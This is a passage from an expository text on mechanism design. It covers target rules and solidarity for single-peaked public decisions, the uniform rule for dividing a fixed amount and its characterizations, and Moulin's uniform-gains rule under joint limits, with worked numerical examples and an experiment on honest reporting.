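Under the median, the average and the uniform phantom rule, either change of mind helps the resident who was already at 0.9 and hurts the other resident whose peak did not change. The midpoint rule ignores the middle peak, but it fails when the lowest peak moves, because raising the outcome from 0.50 to 0.55 helps the resident at 0.9 and hurts the one at 0.2. Choosing the lowest peak passes both tests. When the lowest peak moves, the outcome rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the residents at 0.2 and 0.9 both gain.

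### Target rules

The last two rules in the table are target rules. A target rule returns a fixed point, the target, whenever that point lies between the lowest and highest peaks. Otherwise it returns the peak nearest to the target. With a target of 0.5, the three residents get 0.5, but residents with peaks at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 would get 0.6.

This is the phantom rule with all n−1 phantoms at the target. If the target lies between the outer peaks, at most n−1 peaks are below it and at most n−1 are above it, so it is the median of the 2n−1 peaks and phantoms. If every peak is above the target, the phantoms fill the lowest n−1 places and the median is the lowest peak. Likewise, if every peak is below the target, the median is the highest peak. Target rules are therefore efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof. The target is 0 for "choose the lowest peak", 1 for "choose the highest peak" and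 1/2 for phantom-half.

In effect, the target is a status quo. The group leaves it only if every voter wants to move in the same direction, and then moves only as far as the voter who wants to move least.

These rules satisfy both principles. Consider the voters whose preferences stay the same. If the target lies between their lowest and highest peaks, the outcome is the target, whatever other voters report. If the target lies below all their peaks, the outcome lies between the target and their lowest peak. They all prefer higher outcomes within that range, so any change in the outcome helps all of them or hurts all of them. The same argument applies if the target lies above all their peaks, and it holds whether other voters change their preferences or new voters join.

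### Why efficiency leaves nothing else

Thomson proved in 1993 that, for a fixed group of at least three voters with any single-peaked preferences, the target rules are the only efficient rules that satisfy replacement-domination. Ching and Thomson (1993), in *Population-Monotonic Solutions in Public Good Economies with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that when the group may grow, the only efficient rules that satisfy population monotonicity are the target rules that use the same target for groups of every size. Neither theorem assumes strategy-proofness or anonymity.

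The case of three voters shows why. Suppose A's peak is at 0, C's is at 1 and B's is somewhere in between. Every outcome lies between the peaks of A and C, so the outcome must stay where it is if B's preferences change. It also doesn't matter which voters are at 0 and 1. B can move to 0, then A to 1, then C to 0, all without changing the outcome, because the other two voters are at opposite ends each time. The rule therefore returns the same point a whenever one voter is at 0 and another is at 1.

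Now suppose the lowest peak rises from 0 to some point p. At first A's peak is at 0, B's at p and C's at 1, so the outcome is a. Then A's peak moves to p. By efficiency, the new outcome y lies between p and 1. If a also lies there, both outcomes are between the peaks of B and C, so y must equal a. If a is below p, C gains from the rise to y, so B must not lose. But if y were above p, B could prefer a to y, and this preference would affect neither outcome because A and C hold the outer peaks. So y must equal p.

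The outcome is therefore a or p, whichever is higher. The same argument works for lowering the highest peak from 1, so the rule is a target rule with target a. Any further voters have the same role as B. The step about B's dislike of high outcomes uses lopsided preferences, but Rakesh Vohra showed in 1999 that the theorem also holds when people care only about distance from their peaks.

Efficiency and solidarity are both necessary. A rule that always returns 0.3 satisfies both solidarity principles but is inefficient when everyone wants 0.8. A rule that always picks one particular voter's peak is efficient, but when that peak changes, some of the other voters can gain while others lose.

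If a rule is efficient, a newcomer cannot make everyone in the original group better off, because the outcome was already efficient for them. Solidarity then requires that they all lose if the outcome changes. For example, with a target of 0.5, two residents who want 0.6 and 0.9 get 0.6. If a third resident who wants 0.1 arrives, the outcome drops to 0.5, which is worse for both of the original residents.

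### The clash with proportional shares

When the resident at 0.2 moves to 0.9, the uniform phantom rule raises the outcome from 1/3 to 2/3, which hurts the resident at 0.1. A newcomer can also hurt an existing voter. With two voters at 0 and 1, the outcome is 1/2. If a third voter joins at 1, the outcome rises to 2/3, farther from the voter at 0.

With three or more voters, no proportional rule satisfies replacement-domination, even if strategy-proofness is dropped. A proportional rule must return k/n when k of the n voters want 1 and the others want 0. If one voter switches from 0 to 1 while at least one other voter remains at each end, the outcome rises by 1/n, which benefits the voters already at 1 and harms those still at 0. The average is proportional, so it violates replacement-domination in this way.

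The choice depends on whether the resident at 0.1 has a fair complaint. Under solidarity, the neighbour's change of mind is luck, which should not help some of the others and hurt the rest. On the view behind proportional shares, each resident controls a third of the fund, and the neighbour has moved their own third to the other side. The resident at 0.1 has lost an ally but never had a claim on the ally's money. This is a good answer for a fund to which everyone contributed equally, but a weaker one for a thermostat, where the number of people who agree with you may be just luck.

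Individual fair share is easier to combine with solidarity. It requires all phantoms to lie between 1/n and 1−1/n, so a target rule satisfies it exactly when its target lies in that interval. If the target must be the same for groups of every size, including pairs, it has to be 1/2. With this target, no voter is ever more than 1/2 from the outcome, which is a much stronger guarantee than individual fair share. No other efficient and strategy-proof rule guarantees this, because 1/2 is the only outcome within 1/2 of every voter when some voters are at 0 and the rest at 1.

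### What a target costs

With a target of 1/2, as under the midpoint rule, one voter who wants to spend everything can make a town spend half its fund when the other 99 voters want to spend nothing. The total distance from the voters' peaks is then 50, compared with 1 at the median, and the total utility is 50 instead of 99. With this target, total utility is always at least half of the best possible total, and this example is close to that limit.

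The lone voter's presence moves the outcome by 0.5 for each of the 99, and they can do nothing about it, even if a hundred more voters join them at 0. A town with thousands of residents will probably have someone on each side of the target. In that case it will spend the same amount every year, however opinion shifts, so most of the power would lie with whoever chose the target.

A group might still accept such a rule if its members regard an existing arrangement as fair and want to depart from it only when nobody objects. Partners who have always split their profits evenly between savings and spending could reasonably treat 1/2 this way. For a yearly public budget, the drawbacks of this strict form of solidarity seem to outweigh its benefits.

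### Lists of sites and lotteries

Allowing a rule to return something other than a single point adds few rules to choose from. *Solidarity for public goods under single-peaked preferences* (Klaus and Protopapas, 2020) lets a rule return a set of points, such as a list of candidate sites for a hospital that the town will build only if it needs one. Residents don't know which site the town would use, so they compare two lists by the best and worst site on each. A resident prefers one list to another if its best and worst sites are both at least as good as the other's and at least one of them is better.

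Population monotonicity and efficiency then allow a target interval as well as a target point. The rule returns the part of the interval that lies between the lowest and highest peaks, or the peak nearest the interval if no part does. With a target interval from 0.3 to 0.6, two residents with peaks at 0.4 and 0.5 get the list from 0.4 to 0.5. A newcomer with a peak at 0 extends the list down to 0.3, and a newcomer with a peak at 1 extends it up to 0.6.

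Replacement-domination rules out every interval longer than a point. Suppose the two residents, at 0.4 and 0.5, care about distance. The newcomer at 0 moves the worst site farther from the resident at 0.5 but not from the one at 0.4, who already had a site 0.1 away. The newcomer at 1 moves it farther from the resident at 0.4 but not from the one at 0.5. Neither arrival helps one resident and hurts the other, so population monotonicity holds. But if the newcomer changes their peak from 0 to 1, the resident at 0.5 gains and the one at 0.4 loses.

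The restriction also applies to lotteries. Ehlers and Klaus (2001), in *Solidarity and Probabilistic Target Rules*, prove that a random rule that is efficient and satisfies either principle must be a target rule. Random Rank, for instance, picks one of the three residents' peaks with equal chances. When the resident at 0.2 moves to 0.9, the chance of a park of 0.9 doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, which benefits only one of the other two residents.

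### Road networks

A town may need to place a hospital on a network of roads instead of a single line. If the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops, a target rule chooses the target if it lies on a route between two voters' peaks, and otherwise the point on any such route that is nearest to the target. Suppose three roads meet at a junction, with a village at the end of each, and the target is the first village. If the voters' peaks are split between the other two villages, the rule places the hospital at the junction, even though it is no voter's peak.

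Thomson's theorem extends easily to trees with fewer endpoints than voters. Vohra proved it on trees for any group of at least three voters. Klaus extended Vohra's result in *Target rules for public choice economies on tree networks* (2001) and showed that population monotonicity can replace replacement-domination if voters care only about distance.

On a loop, such as a circular road around a lake, no efficient rule satisfies either principle when people care only about distance, according to *Solidarity in Choosing a Location on a Cycle*. Such rules do exist if voters' peaks can only be at the corners of a regular polygon inscribed in the circle, and the polygon has few corners.

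### Two facilities

If the town builds two identical libraries on one street, everyone can use whichever they prefer. For this case, Miyagawa (2001), in *Locating libraries on a street*, found that only two efficient rules satisfy replacement-domination when there are at least four residents. The left-peaks rule puts the libraries at the two lowest distinct peaks, and the right-peaks rule puts them at the two highest. If one resident lives at 0, another at 0.1 and 98 at 0.9, the left-peaks rule puts the libraries at 0 and 0.1, and the 98 have to travel 0.8. With only three residents, a rule is efficient and satisfies replacement-domination if it chooses two different peaks whenever it can. Klaus and Protopapas report, from work by Masashi Umezawa, that no rule for two facilities on a tree satisfies both conditions.

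Ehlers (2001), in *Multiple Public Goods and Lexicographic Preferences*, changes one assumption. Residents still go to their preferred library first, but it may not have the book they want. If two plans offer equally good first choices, residents therefore also care where the other library is. The left-peaks rule then violates replacement-domination. For residents at 0, 0.5 and 1, it builds at 0 and 0.5. If the middle resident moves to 2/3, it builds at 0 and 2/3. The resident at 0 is worse off because the second library is farther away, while the resident at 1 is better off because it is closer.

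With these preferences and at least three residents, a larger family of rules satisfies efficiency and replacement-domination. Each rule uses the single-peaked preference of one imaginary resident. One library goes to the real resident's peak that the imaginary resident likes best, and the other goes to the point on the opposite side of the imaginary peak that the imaginary resident likes equally well. If all the real peaks are on one side of the imaginary peak, both libraries go to the nearest one. For example, if the imaginary resident's peak is at 1/3 and only distance matters to them, residents at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 get libraries at 0.2 and about 0.47. All of these rules are anonymous, and no group can gain by misreporting together. The result differs sharply from Miyagawa's because residents who also care about the second library can object to moves that would otherwise hurt nobody.

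### Voters who don't mind

Target rules also arise from a condition about misreporting. Gordon (2006), in *Public Decisions*, studied solidarity in a general model with a varying population. He found that, for efficient rules and under a condition about replicating the population, solidarity is equivalent to requiring that no group can gain by misreporting together.

De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, arrive at target rules for a fixed group of voters, without assuming solidarity. Each voter either has a single-peaked preference or is indifferent between all outcomes. Indifference can represent abstaining or voting for "none of the above". A target rule with a default applies the target rule to the voters who have a peak, and returns a separate default point if nobody has one. Suppose a town uses a target of 0.5 and a default of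 0.2. It spends 0.2 if everyone abstains and 0.9 if the only voter with a peak wants 0.9. If a second voter wants 0.1, it spends 0.5.

Their theorem covers groups of at least three and requires two things of a rule. Every point on the scale must be the outcome for some set of reports, which is much weaker than efficiency. The rule must also be pairwise strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting alone, and no two voters can misreport together so that one gains and the other doesn't lose. The only rules that meet both requirements are the target rules with a default. The two requirements together also imply efficiency and anonymity.

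Indifferent voters matter here because they can help others without making themselves worse off. Suppose A wants 0, B wants 1 and C is indifferent, and the town applies the uniform phantom rule to the voters who have a peak. The outcome is 1/2. If C pretends to want 1, the outcome rises to 2/3, which helps B and leaves C no worse off. To prevent this, C's report must never affect the outcome when A and B are at opposite ends of the scale. Replacement-domination placed exactly this restriction on the third voter, and it leads to the same rules.

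With two voters, other rules are possible. One picks voter 1's peak, or voter 2's peak if voter 1 is indifferent, or 0 if both are. Nobody can profit from a favour, because the only voter who could do one either already has their favourite outcome or has nobody to help. The same order of priority fails with three voters, since an indifferent voter 1 could report voter 3's peak and overrule voter 2.

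How strongly this supports target rules depends on how likely such favours are. If every voter has a peak, all phantom rules already prevent them. De and colleagues prove that even if some voters have no peak, any efficient and strategy-proof rule prevents joint misreports that make every participant strictly better off. The uniform phantom rule, applied to the voters who have a peak, is such a rule, since none of them gains by misreporting it or by abstaining. A town that uses it is vulnerable only to residents who don't care about the result but would cast a false ballot to help a neighbour. That seems a smaller risk than letting one voter in a hundred keep the outcome at the target against the wishes of the other 99.

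## Dividing a fixed amount: the uniform rule

Different ideas of fairness lead to different rules when a group makes a common decision, but most of them lead to the same rule, the uniform rule, when the group divides a fixed amount and each person cares only about their own share.

In the division problem, a group must divide all of a fixed amount among its members, and each person has a single-peaked preference over the size of their own share. Suppose three workers must cover 12 hours of work at a fixed hourly wage. Each wants some pay and some free time, and their peaks are 2, 5 and 9 hours. The peaks add up to 16, so there is too little work. With 18 hours to cover, there would be too much, since all of it must be done.

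The problem also arises in markets. *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences* (Thomson 2014) gives the example of a good whose price cannot adjust when buyers want more than sellers offer, so somebody has to ration it.

Efficiency is easy to check in this problem. If one worker has more than their peak and another has less, moving a little work from the first to the second helps both. An efficient division therefore gives nobody more than their peak when the peaks add up to more than the work available, and nobody less than their peak when they add up to less. Every division of this kind is also efficient. In a shortage, for example, giving one worker more means giving another less, and the second worker is worse off because they already had no more than their peak.

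### A common limit

The uniform rule gives each person their peak or a common limit λ. If the peaks add up to at least the total amount, a person with peak p receives min{p, λ}. If they add up to less, the person receives max{p, λ}. The rule sets λ so that the shares add up to the total.

If there are 12 hours to divide, the rule sets a maximum of 5 hours per worker, and the workers get 2, 5 and 5. If there are 18, it sets a minimum of 4, and they get 4, 5 and 9.

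The rule can also be pictured as handing out the hours gradually. All three workers get equal amounts until each has 2 hours. The 2-hour worker then stops, and the other two continue equally until each has 5. The 9-hour worker takes the next 4 hours alone. Once all three have their peaks, at 16 hours in total, any extra work goes first to the worker with the fewest hours.

Both divisions are envy-free, meaning no worker would rather have another's share. With 12 hours, only the 9-hour worker falls short of their peak, and nobody else has a larger share. Each worker also does at least as well as with an equal split, which would give everyone 4 hours. Thomson calls this the equal-division lower bound.

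The uniform rule's division has the smallest gap between the largest and smallest shares of any efficient division, and also the smallest variance. *More on the Uniform Allocation Rule* (de Frutos and Massó, 1995) uses Lorenz dominance, a standard way of comparing inequality. One division dominates another if, for every k, its k smallest shares add up to at least as much as the other's. The paper shows that the uniform rule is the only efficient rule whose division dominates every other efficient division.

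One objection is that the worker who wants 9 hours bears the whole shortage, while the others get exactly what they want. The rule would also give a worker who wanted 6 hours the same amount as the one who wants 9. A more even-handed rule might make everybody give up something.

### The proportional rule

The proportional rule scales every peak by the same factor. With 12 hours to divide and peaks that total 16, each worker gets three quarters of their peak, or 1.5, 3.75 and 6.75 hours. This division is efficient.

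However, the 5-hour worker now gets less than an equal share of 4 hours, although they want more than 4. Each worker can also gain by overstating what they want if the others report honestly. The 5-hour worker can get exactly 5 hours by claiming about 7.9, the 2-hour worker can get 2 by claiming 2.8, and the 9-hour worker can raise their share from 6.75 to about 7.6 by claiming all 12.

If all the workers exaggerate, they can end up reporting 4.8, 12 and 12 hours. The proportional rule then gives them 2, 5 and 5 hours, the same as the uniform rule would give for their true peaks. No worker can do better by changing their report, because the first two get their peaks and the third already claims all 12 hours. Thomson proves that every equilibrium gives the uniform division of the true peaks under a version of the proportional rule that treats a surplus as the mirror image of a shortage. The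 same is true of the rule that puts everybody at an equal distance from their peak, as far as possible. Similarly, when a common decision is made by averaging votes, strategic voters end up at the outcome of the uniform phantom rule.

A group that wants proportional sacrifice therefore gets it only if people report their peaks honestly. Under the uniform rule, no one has a reason to misreport. The 9-hour worker wants more than the limit of 5, but any report above 5 leaves the limit unchanged, and a report below 5 cannot raise their share. The other two workers already receive their peaks.

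### Sprumont's theorem

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that the uniform rule is the only efficient, strategy-proof and anonymous rule for this problem. He also proved that this holds with envy-freeness in place of anonymity. Ching (1994), in *An alternative characterization of the uniform rule*, showed that either condition can be weakened to equal treatment of equals, which requires that two people with the same preference do equally well.

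Anonymity implies this condition, because swapping two identical ballots changes nothing, so the two people must get equal shares. Envy-freeness implies it too, because otherwise the person who did worse would envy the other.

Each requirement is necessary, as the other rules in the table show.

| Rule | Shares of 12 hours | Shares of 18 hours | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 9 | none |
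| Equal split | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6 | efficiency |
| Proportional | 1.5, 3.75, 6.75 | 2.25, 5.63, 10.13 | strategy-proofness |
| Queue, 9-hour worker first and 2-hour worker last | 0, 3, 9 | 4, 5, 9 | equal treatment |

In a queue, people choose their shares in a fixed order from whatever is left, except that the last person must take the rest.

The first step of the proof shows that, with the other reports fixed, an efficient and strategy-proof rule gives a worker a share that depends on their preference only through its peak. Suppose two reports with the same peak gave the worker different shares. The total of the peaks would be the same in both cases, so by efficiency both shares would lie on the same side of the worker's peak, and one would be nearer to it. A worker whose honest report led to the farther share would gain by sending the other report, which strategy-proofness rules out.

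As in a common decision, the shares a worker can get by changing their report form an interval, and the worker gets the share in it closest to their peak. The ends of the interval are the shares the worker would get by reporting 0 and by reporting the whole amount. For example, when the uniform rule divides 12 hours, the 9-hour worker can get anything from 3.5 to 5 hours, so they get 5. The 2-hour worker can get anything from 0 to 4 hours, so they get 2.

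It remains to show that the ends of these stretches must be the same as the uniform rule's. Sprumont does this with a recursive formula. Chen's (2026) argument in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* is shorter when applied to this problem and requires only equal treatment of equals.

Suppose first that every worker reports either 0 or 12. If they all report the same number, equal treatment gives them equal shares. If some report 0 and others 12, the peaks add up to at least 12, so by efficiency those who reported 0 get nothing, and by equal treatment the others split the 12 hours equally. Every rule that meets the requirements therefore agrees with the uniform rule in these cases.

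Suppose one worker reports a number between 0 and 12 while the others still report 0 or 12. That worker's share is their peak, limited by what they would get from reporting 0 or 12, and the previous step has already fixed both of those amounts. If any of the others report 12, those reporting 12 split the remaining hours equally and those reporting 0 get nothing. If none do, those reporting 0 split the remaining hours equally. Again, only one division is possible. The same reasoning then covers two workers with reports in between, then three, and so on up to all of them.

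Sprumont assumed that preferences are continuous, which means that nearly equal shares are nearly equally good. Weymark (1999) showed in *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible* that the theorem holds without this assumption.

The uniform rule also prevents any group from misreporting together so that one member gains and none loses, provided that people keep the shares they receive. If workers can transfer hours, the 2-hour worker can claim to want 4 hours, so that the rule gives everyone 4, and then hand 2 hours to the 9-hour worker. The final division is 2, 4 and 6. The 9-hour worker gains an hour, the 2-hour worker loses nothing, and the 5-hour worker is an hour short. Even with transfers, the uniform rule prevents joint misreports in which everyone who misreports comes out strictly ahead.

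### People with unequal claims

Some groups have good reasons not to treat everyone alike. A worker may have seniority, or a gardener may have tended half of a shared plot for years. In *Strategy-Proof Allotment Rules*, Barberà, Jackson and Neme (1997) dropped equal treatment, kept efficiency and strategy-proofness, and added replacement monotonicity, which requires that when one person's new report raises their own share, nobody else's share rises. The rules that satisfy all three are the sequential allotment rules.

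Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2023), in *All sequential allotment rules are obviously strategy-proof*, describe these rules as a process that starts from guaranteed shares, with one set for shortages and another for surpluses. In a shortage, anyone who wants no more than their guarantee gets their peak and leaves. The unused part of their guarantee goes toward raising the others' guarantees, and the process repeats until everything has been handed out.

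Suppose the 9-hour worker's seniority entitles them to half of the 12 hours, and the guarantees are 3, 3 and 6. The 2-hour worker takes 2 hours, leaving 1 to redistribute. If the rule splits this hour in the same ratio as the remaining guarantees, the 5-hour worker gets 3⅓ hours and the 9-hour worker gets 6⅔. A different rule could give the whole hour to the 5-hour worker. Either rule must ensure that guarantees never fall during the process and that nobody can improve their own guarantee by misreporting.

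The uniform rule is the member of this family with equal guarantees and equal increases. The queue is at the other extreme. The person at the front is guaranteed everything in a shortage and nothing in a surplus, and so always gets their peak. The family therefore includes rules that few people would call fair. If everybody must do at least as well as with some agreed division, such as 3, 3 and 6, the guarantees for shortage and for surplus must both equal that division.

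Sprumont's theorem thus depends heavily on equal treatment. Efficiency and strategy-proofness alone allow a rule to favor some people over others in almost any way, so a group has to decide separately whose claims are equal.

### Other kinds of fairness, the same rule

The uniform rule also has several characterizations that don't involve misreporting. Many divisions can be both efficient and envy-free. For example, dividing 12 hours into shares of 2, 4 and 6 qualifies if the worker whose peak is 5 hours likes 4 hours at least as much as 6, but it causes envy if that worker prefers 6. A rule that uses only peaks must choose the same division in both cases. Thomson proves that the uniform rule is the only efficient and envy-free rule of this kind.

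Another approach is solidarity, which can mean that when the amount to divide changes, everybody gains or everybody loses. The uniform rule does not quite meet this standard. If the work grows from 12 to 18 hours, the 9-hour worker gains and the 2-hour worker, who now has to do 4 hours, loses. No envy-free rule meets the standard, and neither does any rule that makes everyone at least as well off as under an equal split.

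The difficulty comes from changes that turn a shortage into a surplus or the reverse, so Thomson limits the condition to changes that don't. The uniform rule is then the only efficient and envy-free rule that satisfies the condition, provided that each person would rather have nothing than some large enough amount. In a shortage, the result holds without this assumption.

When work is short, everyone wants more of it, so solidarity means that nobody's share falls as the amount grows. Because the shares add up to the amount, none of them can jump. With only a few hours to hand out, envy-freeness requires equal shares for all who want work, since anyone with less would envy anyone with more. As the amount grows, the 9-hour worker could get more than the 5-hour worker without causing envy only by jumping to a share so far above 5 hours that the 5-hour worker would not prefer it. Since shares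 can't jump, the two rise together until the 5-hour worker reaches their peak. This is the process that defines the uniform rule.

Thomson reports similar theorems for changes in the population and in other people's preferences. These too cover only changes that don't turn a shortage into a surplus or the reverse. They also assume replication invariance, which means that if each person gains an identical twin and the amount doubles, everyone gets the same share as before.

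A rule is consistent if, when some people leave with their shares and the rule divides what remains among the others, the others get the same shares as before. With 12 hours, suppose the 2-hour worker does their 2 hours and goes home. The other two have 10 hours left, and the uniform rule still gives them 5 each. Consistency prevents complaints partway through a division. The uniform rule is the only consistent rule that is efficient and envy-free.

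Each of these theorems assumes a condition such as envy-freeness or the comparison with an equal split, so they are not independent arguments for the uniform rule. The proportional rule fails these conditions, but it is also consistent and satisfies the limited forms of solidarity. Someone who thinks that a person who wants twice as much should get twice as much will reject such conditions, and will find no reason in the theorems to change their mind. For them, the strongest argument for the uniform rule is still that people can gain by exaggerating under the proportional rule.

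### Manipulations that people would notice

A group might tolerate a rule that people can manipulate in theory if they are unlikely to notice how. In 2020, Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed a test for which manipulations are easy to notice. They call a profitable misreport obvious if its worst possible result is better than the worst from an honest report, or if its best possible result is better than the best from an honest report. A person can spot such a misreport without knowing what others report.

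Under an efficient rule, an honest person's best possible result is always their peak, so only the worst cases matter. The proportional rule fails this test. If the 9-hour worker reports honestly and the others both claim all 12 hours, this worker gets only about 3.3 hours. Claiming 12 hours guarantees them at least 4. If they care only about distance from 9, every possible result of claiming 12 is better than the worst result of honesty.

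Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2023), in *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules*, found a large family of efficient rules that are not obviously manipulable, which they call simple rules. In a shortage, a simple rule gives anyone who wants no more than an equal share their peak, and gives everyone else something between an equal share and their peak. The three workers could receive 2, 4 and 6, or 2, 5 and 5. Weakening strategy-proofness to this condition therefore leaves many more rules to choose from.

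If the rule must also be consistent, only the uniform rule is left. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) proves that no other rule is efficient, consistent and not obviously manipulable while meeting the equal-division guarantee. This guarantee requires only that a person whose peak is exactly an equal share gets that share.

Consistency matters because an equal share can grow when people leave. Take the division of 2, 4 and 6. Once the 2-hour worker leaves with their 2 hours, the other two have 10 hours to divide, so an equal share is now 5. That is the 5-hour worker's peak, so the guarantee entitles them to 5 hours. Consistency requires that they already had 5 before anyone left, so the original division must be 2, 5 and 5.

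Without consistency, a rule can treat people unfairly in special cases. For example, it could follow the uniform rule except when the first two workers each want all 12 hours and the third wants none, and then give them 4, 8 and 0. The first worker gets less than the second despite having the same preference. But any other report could also leave the first worker with 4 hours or fewer, so no misreport is obviously better. Consistency would require the same 4 and 8 hours after the third worker leaves. An equal share would then be 6 hours, so the first worker would have an obvious reason to lie.

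The theorem implies that a group that wants consistency cannot get a better rule by accepting manipulations that people are unlikely to notice.

### Do people report honestly?

In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) tested the uniform rule with 160 participants at Texas A&M University. In each of 12 rounds, pairs of participants divided 20 units. The experimenters gave each person a peak, showed both peaks to both people, and paid them more the closer their share was to their peak. With two people, the uniform rule gives each 10 units if both peaks are on the same side of 10. Otherwise, the person whose peak is closer to 10 gets their peak and the other gets the rest.

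The researchers compared four ways of running the rule. In the direct version, both people report at the same time. In the sequential version, one reports after seeing the other's report. In the live version, both see each other's current report and the resulting shares, and can change their own reports until time runs out.

The step-by-step version comes from Arribillaga and colleagues, who proved that a group can run any sequential allotment rule in a way that makes honesty obviously best. Both people start with 10 units and ask for one more, one fewer or no change. If one wants more and the other fewer, units pass between them one at a time until somebody stops. Someone who wants 3 units risks nothing by asking for fewer, because they can stop at any point and will never end up further from 3 than they started.

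| Version | Honest behaviour | Best response to the other person | Pairs that reached the uniform division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 35% | 71% | 49% |
| Sequential | 35% (first), 37% (second) | 61% (first), 86% (second) | 54% |
| Step by step | 46% | 62% | 44% |
| Live | 50% | 88% | 74% |

In the direct version, only about a third of reports were honest. Many of the others did no harm, because different reports often lead to the same share. When the peaks were 3 and 4, any two reports of 10 or less gave both people 10 units, and 79% of pairs reached that division. When the peaks were 5 and 17, only 21% of pairs reached the uniform division.

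The step-by-step version did no better than the direct one, although it should have been the easiest. Participants chose the right first move only 57% of the time, though once they were moving in the right direction, they nearly always kept going. A single wrong move could end the process for both people. With peaks of 4 and 16, both had to act correctly at seven points in a row, and only 20% of pairs reached the uniform division.

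The live version did best for every pair of peaks. Brown and colleagues suggest that people could see which reports worked well, and that an honest report was the one they never needed to change when the other person's report changed. The advantage is large, though only 24 participants used this version. The live version is also easy to copy, since any group that collects reports online could show provisional shares before the deadline.

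The experiment used pairs who knew each other's peaks, so its results may not fully apply to a large group where nobody knows what the others want. Harmless misreports are harder to find in such a group, so people have more reason to report honestly, though they may not do so more often.

### Why the requirements fit together here

Efficiency, fairness and strategy-proofness are much harder to combine in general. Sprumont points to results from the 1970s, by Leonid Hurwicz and others, showing that impossibility theorems like Gibbard and Satterthwaite's also hold in exchange economies. When people trade several goods, an efficient division depends on how much of one good each person would give up for another, and people can misstate these rates to get better terms.

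With one good and single-peaked preferences, efficiency depends only on whether the peaks add up to more or less than the amount to be divided. In a shortage, everyone who isn't satisfied wants more, and in a surplus they want less. There are no terms of trade to influence, and the only question is how to spread the shortage or surplus. A common limit spreads it evenly, and people who would like a different limit cannot move it in their favour by changing their reports.

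A common decision lacks this feature because the dissatisfied voters want to move it in opposite directions. A division can also lack it if the group places joint limits on the shares.

Thomson reports that if the amount may vary, the three requirements stay compatible when single-peaked preferences are extended to let people have a range of equally good favourite amounts, but not when any other kind of continuous preferences is added.

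In *On strategy-proofness and the salience of single-peakedness in a private goods allotment*, Chatterji, Massó and Serizawa (2025) ask what preferences people can have if a strategy-proof rule uses only peaks, rations everyone in the same direction and never leaves anyone worse off than some fixed entitlement, such as an equal share. If any amount can be somebody's peak and the range of possible preferences is rich enough, each person must like amounts less and less on the way from their peak to their entitlement, and must like everything beyond the entitlement less than the entitlement.

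Suppose a worker would ideally work 2 hours, but would rather work 8 than 4 because a short day barely pays for the commute. If two other workers also want 2 hours each and there are 12 hours to cover, the uniform rule gives everyone 4. If the first worker instead claims to want all 12, the rule gives that worker 8 hours and the others 2 each. All three are better off than if the first worker had reported honestly.

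## Shares under joint limits, and the exchange of objects

The uniform rule applies when the only restriction on the shares is their total, but groups often face further limits. A contract may cap what any two partners own together, or only some workers may know how to do a particular job. In *One-dimensional mechanism design*, Moulin proved that a fair rule that never rewards lying still exists in most such problems, provided that each person cares only about a single number assigned to them.

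The group chooses a list of numbers, one for each person, from a closed convex set of feasible lists. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that any mixture of two feasible lists, such as their average, is also feasible. If everyone has single-peaked preferences over their own number, there is an efficient rule under which no group can misreport together so that one member gains and none loses.

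A queue, in which people choose in a fixed order, also has these properties, but Moulin's rule is fair in three further ways. It treats people alike if the limits treat them alike. Nobody envies a person whose place they could take without breaking the limits. And everybody does at least as well as under a benchmark that the group chooses in advance, such as an equal split.

### Equal movements from a benchmark

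The uniform-gains rule starts at the benchmark and moves each person towards their peak, never past it. Among the feasible lists that do this, it picks the one whose smallest movement is largest, breaking ties by the second-smallest movement, and so on. Economists call this the leximin ordering.

The three workers who want 2, 5 and 9 hours have 12 hours to cover, so the benchmark is 4 hours each. The first worker wants to move down by 2, and the others want to move up by 1 and 5. Since the total is fixed, upward and downward movements must balance, so the best the rule can do is move the first worker down by 2 and each of the others up by 1. The shares are 2, 5 and 5, as under the uniform rule. Moulin shows that the two rules always agree when the total is the only restriction.

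In a common decision, everyone must be assigned the same number, so people can only move away from the benchmark together. The uniform-gains rule is then a target rule whose target is the benchmark.

A market is another special case. Each person's number is the amount they buy, or minus the amount they sell, and the numbers must add up to 0. In the benchmark, no one trades. If one person wants to buy 5 units and two others want to sell 2 and 6, the buyer buys all 5, and the sellers sell 2 and 3.

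Convexity protects the rule against misreporting. Suppose the rule chooses a list x when everyone is honest, and someone who is short of their peak could get a better number in another list, x′, by lying. Any lie that helps must claim a peak at least as far out as their number in x, so the rule could still have chosen x but ranked x′ above it. By convexity, a list a tiny step from x towards x′ is also feasible. It takes nobody past their true peak, and the leximin ordering ranks it above x, so the rule could not have chosen x from the honest reports. Moulin extends the argument to groups.

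Envy-freeness also relies on convexity. If one person envied another whose place they could take, the group could shift their two numbers slightly towards each other. This would make the two movements more equal, so the original list could not have been the best.

### Four partners and a cap

In Moulin's example, four partners divide 100 shares in a joint venture, and no two of them may hold more than 66 together. They want 10, 15, 35 and 40 shares, which add up to 100, so without the cap everyone would get their peak. With the cap, the partners who want 35 and 40 can have at most 66 between them, which leaves at least 34 for the other two, who want only 25 in total.

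The benchmark share is 25 each. The two larger shares can rise by at most 16 in total, and the two smaller ones must fall by the same total. The changes are most equal when every share moves by 8, so the uniform-gains rule gives 17, 17, 33 and 33.

The division 17, 17, 30 and 36 is also efficient, even though the partners with the two smaller shares have more than they want and the other two have less. Chen explains that no improvement could lower either of the two larger shares, and the cap stops their sum from rising, so neither can change. The two smaller shares must then still add up to 34, so lowering one would raise the other.

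This division moves the partners 8, 8, 5 and 11 shares from the benchmark. It leaves the two larger partners 5 and 4 short of their peaks, while the uniform-gains rule leaves them 2 and 7 short, so someone who compares shortfalls might prefer this division. But if the partner who wants 35 shares cares only about distance from that peak, they would envy the other partner, because they would rather have 36 shares than 30. The uniform-gains rule gives both partners 33, so neither envies the other.

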